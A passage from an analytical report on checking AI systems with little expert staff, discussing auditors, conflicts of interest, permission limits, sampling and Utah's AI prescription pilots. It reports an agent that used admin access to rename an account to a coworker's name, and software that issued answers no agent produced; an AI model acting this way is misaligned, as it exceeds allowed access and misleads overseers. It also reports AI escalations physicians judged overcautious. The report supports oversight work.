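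Whether there are enough auditors depends on what they have to check. Suppose that examining the AI at one hospital takes two auditors two weeks a year. Covering all 6,200 American hospitals would then take about 560 full-time auditors. A large country could manage that, but it is far beyond present activity, since URAC had signed only about ten contracts by the end of 2025. Its chief executive says that organisations don't seek accreditation until regulators require it, and regulators don't require it until more organisations have it. The low number may therefore reflect weak demand more than a shortage of auditors. A legal requirement would quickly show whether there are enough auditors, but it might also tempt them to rush.

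### The price of depending on outsiders

Outside experts often work for someone with an interest in the result. CHAI's *Assurance Resource Providers* describes a service in which the model's developer approves what the performance report must cover, and publishing the results is optional. A developer could therefore pay for a test and keep a bad result private. Hospitals can have an interest too. Duke leads a network that advises smaller institutions on AI, and DIHI reports that it is also licensing its own AI platform to other health systems. That does not mean Duke's advice is biased, but a health centre considering the platform should get advice from somebody else.

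Compulsory publication would remove much of this problem. Having buyers commission the tests together would too, although the buyers would then have to pay for them.

Relying on one provider's tests also exposes every customer to whatever those tests miss. Version 1 of the sepsis model went to many hospitals, and its weaknesses became public because researchers at several of them tested it independently. If all of those hospitals had trusted the company's figures, the problem might have lasted much longer. To prevent this, it is enough for some hospitals, including small and rural ones, to test independently and tell the others what they find.

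Local knowledge is harder to replace. The San Francisco clinicians who objected to double-booking drew on experience of their own clinic that an outside analyst would probably lack. A hospital that outsources all its checking may also gradually lose the staff who could judge whether it is done well.

Much of the cost of shared expertise is the same for a customer of any size. If connecting a hospital to a monitoring service cost a hypothetical $50,000 a year, that would be $2 per admission at a hospital with 25,000 admissions and $100 at one with 500. Providers facing more liability may also raise their prices, or stop selling to hospitals without specialist staff. Herr and colleagues want large technology companies to include the most secure versions of their products at no extra charge, or to cover the cost for small firms, which would in effect make large customers subsidise small ones.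 This is affordable for a software setting that costs almost nothing to copy, but much less so for an expert's time. Without a public or charitable subsidy, the smallest hospitals would probably be the last to get that time.

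## Arranging work so that less expert checking is needed

An organisation that cannot hire or borrow an expert can change the work so that it needs less expert time. It can use AI for fewer purposes, block irreversible actions, choose tasks whose results are easy to test, automatically pass difficult cases to a person, or decide not to use AI at all. Somebody with expertise still has to design most of these arrangements, but that usually takes far less time than checking every output.

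### Limiting what a mistake can do

Utah has allowed several companies to try AI in medicine under temporary exemptions from state rules, and these trials show how narrowly its use can be limited. One company, Doctronic, has an AI system that renews existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs, none of them injectable, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A trial with psychiatric drugs excludes lithium, antipsychotics and anything that requires new laboratory work, and the AI must escalate any case with signs of self-harm, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. A specialist has to draw up such lists, but the same list can be used for every patient.

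Limiting the AI to a short list of drugs does not stop it from overlooking things when it prescribes them. A critic quoted by Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that Doctronic's system cannot measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, whereas a pharmacist can.

Permissions matter more for AI agents, which can act as well as advise. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent had an administrator's account on the company chat. It renamed that account "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. An ordinary account would probably have prevented the renaming, and a time limit would have ended the wait. Neither precaution requires anyone to understand why the agent went wrong.

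Restoring the agent to an earlier state would not have changed the account name back. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs they studied, and that in 56 the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. A restored agent can also repeat a completed action, including a payment. To make an agent's work reversible, a deployer must therefore be able to undo its effects on other systems. The deployer could hold outgoing emails for an hour, or move files to a recycling folder instead of deleting them. Such delays help only if somebody is likely to notice the mistake in time.

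A daily spending limit restricts losses even when nobody notices a malfunction quickly. The most a deployer can lose is roughly the limit multiplied by the number of days before someone checks. Suppose the 12-person recruitment firm lets an agent spend up to £100 a day on job advertisements, and a bookkeeper reads the card statement every Friday. A malfunction then costs at most about £700. The bank has to enforce the limit, because an agent may ignore an instruction to spend less. The limit doesn't prevent errors unrelated to spending, such as ranking a good candidate last.

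Some outputs are easy to test. Anyone can look up a citation, a bookkeeper can see whether the accounts match the bank balance, and a simple program can confirm that a timetable never puts one person in two rooms at once. People sometimes skip even easy tests, as the lawyers did with their citations, so it is safer for software to block the next step until the output passes. An output can still pass and be wrong in ways the test did not examine. For example, the accounts can match the bank balance even though the AI has put half the expenses in the wrong category.

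Automatic fallback transfers a case to a person or stops the system when something unusual happens, but it can also go wrong. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one agent system, a content filter had shut down the agent in charge, and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. A fallback should make it obvious when there is no answer. If the head-scan tool cannot process an image, the emergency doctor needs to see a warning, because they could otherwise mistake the unflagged scan for a healthy one.

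### Choosing which outputs to check

An organisation with a few hours of a specialist's time has to decide how to use them. Suppose an AI system produces 200 outputs a day, of which 10 are wrong, and each review takes six minutes. The table compares a generalist with a 40% catch rate and a specialist with an 80% catch rate. All the figures are invented for illustration.

| Who checks what | Errors in what they check | Hours a day | Errors caught | Errors missed |
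|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist, all 200 outputs | 10 | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| Specialist, the 40 riskiest, good sorting | 7 | 4 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Specialist, the 40 riskiest, mediocre sorting | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Specialist, 40 outputs, sorting no better than chance | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Specialist, all 200 outputs | 10 | 20 | 8 | 2 |

If the sorting is good, the specialist misses fewer errors than the generalist in a fifth of the time. Sorting no better than chance leaves eight of the ten errors in outputs nobody reviews, so the specialist misses 8.4 errors, compared with the generalist's 6. The two miss the same number when the risky pile contains half of the errors.

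More generally, the specialist catches more errors if:

Share of errors in the risky pile > generalist's catch rate ÷ specialist's catch rate

In the earlier experiments, the most expert participants caught about 1.5 to 3.5 times as many errors as the least expert. The sorting would have to put two-thirds of the errors in the risky pile at the low end of that range, but only 29% at the high end. A deployer whose staff know almost nothing about the subject can therefore tolerate rather poor sorting if it can get a specialist for half a day.

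If a deployer sends a specialist only the cases where the AI's confidence is low, confident mistakes go unchecked. The deployer can add simple rules based on the case, such as sending the specialist every scan from a new machine. It should also send cases where an error would be disastrous, even if an error is unlikely.

To test the sorting, the specialist can spend one more hour a day checking ten random outputs from the other 160. Over 20 working days, this would reveal about three errors if the sorting was good and eight if it was useless. Finding six or more would be a reasonable signal to change the sorting, because that would happen in about 8% of such periods with good sorting and 81% with useless sorting. Without the random sample, the specialist would see only the risky pile and could easily conclude that everything was fine.

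### Acne prescriptions in Utah

On 5 October 2026 the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which AI prescribes acne treatments to new patients. The pilot combines several of these arrangements. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system treats adults with mild to moderate acne, offers only creams and other topical treatments, and chooses from treatment plans that people approved in advance. Patients answer questions and photograph their faces. The company's chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, told KSL (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*) that a clinician takes over if patients do not improve or need a drug that isn't topical.

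Physicians check less as the pilot goes on. The last column of the table suggests what evidence would justify moving on from each stage.

| Stage | Physicians' checks | Evidence that would justify moving on |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approve every prescription before the patient receives it | Physicians who have not seen the AI's choice usually make an equally suitable one, and the AI turns away patients who have something other than mild or moderate acne |
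| About the next 500 patients | Review every prescription after the AI has issued it | Serious errors are very rare, reviewers find them in time to stop the treatment, and patients improve about as much as a doctor's patients do |
| Later patients | Review a sample, weekly according to ASCO AI in Oncology | Before any permanent approval, samples are large enough to reveal a decline, and the service does better than what its patients would otherwise have had |

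The company's own description, quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), differs slightly. Under it, two physicians approve each of the first prescriptions. In the last stage, a monthly sample of 10% is reviewed, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

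Those targets are sensible but easy to meet. Nolla says that clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations before the pilot, so the system can meet the first target without improving. A physician who sees the AI's recommendation first may also go along with it, which would raise the agreement rate without making anyone safer. A harmless difference over the strength of a cream counts as much against the rate as a failure to recognise another disease.

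The numbers of patients are also small. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the long-run rate could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. If a fraction *p* of patients would suffer a serious adverse event, the chance of seeing none among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 3% risk would therefore go unseen about one time in 20 with 100 patients, as would a 0.6% risk with 500. Serious harm from acne cream should be much rarer than either, so the better argument for letting the AI issue prescriptions after 100 patients is that the list contains nothing very dangerous.

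Sampling in the last stage saves a lot of physicians' time but is a weak way to find rare mistakes. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, ten of them wrong, and each review takes six minutes. Reviewing a 10% sample takes ten hours instead of 100, but in about a third of months the sample will contain none of the ten errors.

The pilot still needs physicians throughout. By the test for the expertise assumption, part of the protection would remain if they disappeared in the last stage, because the short list would still prevent dangerous prescriptions. But nobody would treat the patients who got worse or notice if the AI began confusing acne with another condition. Nolla supplies the physicians, so a town with no dermatologist can use the service, but the company then largely checks its own product. Fadul advises the company and is also on the team overseeing the pilot.

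Utah has some safeguards against that conflict of interest. The contract for the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires Nolla to have the necessary technical expertise and forbids it to disclaim liability for physical harm. Nolla must also report to the state every month. However, Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.

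### What happened when AI renewed prescriptions

Nolla's pilot has just begun, but Doctronic's, which Utah agreed to in January 2026, has produced some results. In its first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Physicians thought 31% of those escalations were overcautious, according to Fierce Healthcare. They agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. When they wanted more information, a second physician looked at the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the renewals.

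Out of 1,000 requests, that would mean 720 recommended renewals and 280 escalations, about 87 of them unnecessary. The first physician would have questioned about 65 of the 720 renewals, and both physicians would have questioned about 22. Even if Doctronic stopped reviewing renewals, a physician would still need to handle more than a quarter of the requests. The sample was small and the physicians worked with the company, so the state has started an independent review.

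Doctronic says it can adjust the system to escalate less often. This would save physicians' time, but the AI would approve more unsafe renewals unless it also became better at telling them from safe ones.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter objecting that the board had learned of the agreement late and asking the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), mainly because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good defence of the first phase but not of the later ones, in which the AI renews prescriptions before any physician looks at them.

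The state can wait for better evidence before moving the pilot to its next phase, and so far it has. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a planned 250 patients in that phase, followed by 1,000 whose cases physicians review afterwards. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report written after about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the possible harm in each disagreement between the AI and a physician no higher than "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside red team, though, found ways someone might misuse the system.

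### AI as the reviewer

An AI reviewer could read all 200 outputs in the earlier illustration for much less than a person's wages, but how many errors it catches depends heavily on the task. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested found most of the planted errors in legal briefs, while the model that questioned another in Zhang and colleagues' simulations was no help on a hard exam. A deployer therefore cannot assume that a reviewer good at one kind of work will be good at another.

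Even a mediocre AI reviewer may be better than the person it replaces, since people can miss most errors too, as Anthropic's paid testers did with planted dangerous commands. An AI reviewer can also select which outputs a specialist checks. Suppose it catches 84% of the ten errors and 60% of its flags are false alarms, as with the GPT-5 agent on legal briefs. It would flag 21 outputs, which the specialist could check in about two hours, catching 6.7 errors, more than in either of the original arrangements. But if real errors are rarer than the planted ones were, a larger share of the flags will be false.

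These estimates are too optimistic if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. For instance, both models may have learned the same outdated drug dose from the same websites. Suppose four of the ten errors are of this kind, and the reviewer catches none of these and 80% of the other six. It will miss 5.2 errors on average, whereas a developer who had measured the 80% catch rate on unrelated errors would have expected it to miss only two. Adding a second copy of the reviewer that checks independently reduces the number missed to about 4.2, but no number of copies can reduce it below four.

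A model from another company may share fewer errors, though it may have learned from much of the same text. Giving the reviewer different information is probably more useful. For example, it could compare an invoice with the delivery record instead of rereading the invoice. Wang and colleagues similarly judged that most of the agent failures they studied could have been addressed by controls such as an independent judge that reads evidence the agent has ignored, or a fresh check of the agent's beliefs against the outside world. However, nobody reran the tasks with those controls in place.

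A warning also has to lead to a repair. In 31% of the failed runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response fixed it. A deployer that buys an AI reviewer should decide in advance what a flag will trigger, such as a hold on a payment until someone has looked at it.

Somebody also has to check the AI reviewer. Wang and colleagues had Claude read and label every failed run, and they compared its labels with those people had given 88 of the runs. In 37, Claude placed the original error earlier than the step people had marked as decisive. These differences show where a person should look, though they are not necessarily mistakes, since an early error can become decisive later. Wang and colleagues also confirmed one result with a simple text search that involved no AI.

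A deployer can test a reviewer model by mixing outputs with known errors into the ones it checks and counting how many it flags. An expert has to write or confirm the errors but can produce a few dozen in a day, and the deployer can reuse them whenever the reviewer or the model it checks changes. Planted errors may be easier to detect than real ones, so the expert should also read a random sample of outputs that the reviewer has approved.

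### When restraint has a cost

If an organisation cannot limit the damage, test the output or get an expert to look at it, the remaining option is to avoid using AI for that task. How much people lose depends on what they would get instead. The recruitment firm can go back to reading CVs, which takes hours but leaves nobody without a service. A patient who cannot get to a doctor may run out of medicine.

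*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, a Stanford paper, accepts that many patients face physical or financial barriers to visiting a physician. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, makes a similar point about rural areas with too few providers. Such areas also have the fewest people to check an AI system, so allowing only well-staffed organisations to use AI would exclude many of those who could benefit most.

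The American College of Physicians argues that prescription renewals are often more complicated than they look. A refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse, and the College objects to AI approving one without a physician reviewing it at the time. This argument is strong where a physician would otherwise have examined the patient, but weaker where the physician would have approved the request after a glance at the screen, or where the patient would have had no physician at all. The Utah office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) makes a similar comparison when considering whether Doctronic needs patients' full health records. It compares the advantages of having them with the information clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription.

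The small hospital's head-scan tool shows why the alternative matters and why it does not settle the question. Suppose 100 patients with a bleed arrive at night. The emergency doctor alone would spot 70 of the bleeds, and the tool flags 85. After the hospital changes scanners, the tool flags only 60, and nobody notices the drop. The figures are again invented, and the table assumes that the doctor and the tool miss bleeds independently.

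| How the doctor uses the tool | Bleeds found at first | Bleeds found after the new scanner |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 70 | 70 |
| Follows the tool completely | 85 | 60 |
| Reads the scan first, then acts on either their own suspicion or a flag | 95–96 | 88 |

At first, even a doctor who follows the tool blindly finds more bleeds than one without it, so refusing to buy it would harm patients. After the change, blind reliance is worse than having no tool. The third method is better than no tool both before and after the change, because the doctor acts on the tool's flags but never dismisses a suspected bleed just because the tool didn't flag it. The hospital could support this method by making the doctor record a reading before the tool's result appears. The method would produce more false alarms, and the hospital would need somewhere to send the extra scans, such as a remote radiology service.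 A tired doctor may also start recording "no bleed" automatically and waiting for the tool.

Some patients may have other options if an AI service is unavailable. A pharmacist might be able to renew a prescription, or a patient might be willing to wait two days for a video appointment. Companies have an interest in making the alternative look bad. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that people not taking their medicine as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that difficulty getting prescriptions accounts for about 30% of the problem. Even if both figures are right, they do not show how many of those people would use an AI service or take their medicine because of it. After three months, Utah's AI office still had no robust evidence of benefits.

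Nolla's pilot could help fill that gap if the company asked each patient what they would have done without the app. A patient who would otherwise have seen a dermatologist next week gains some convenience but loses an in-person examination. Someone who has had untreated acne for years because they could not afford an appointment gains much more from the same $4.99 subscription. If most users would have seen a dermatologist soon anyway, the shortage of doctors is a poor reason to accept less checking.

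A decision not to use AI also works only if staff follow it. Staff at some American firms that have not adopted AI already use it for their work. If a clinic bans AI without giving its staff another way to save time, they may paste patients' details into a chatbot on their own phones, with no short list of treatments, no limits on what the chatbot can do and no physician reviewing a sample.
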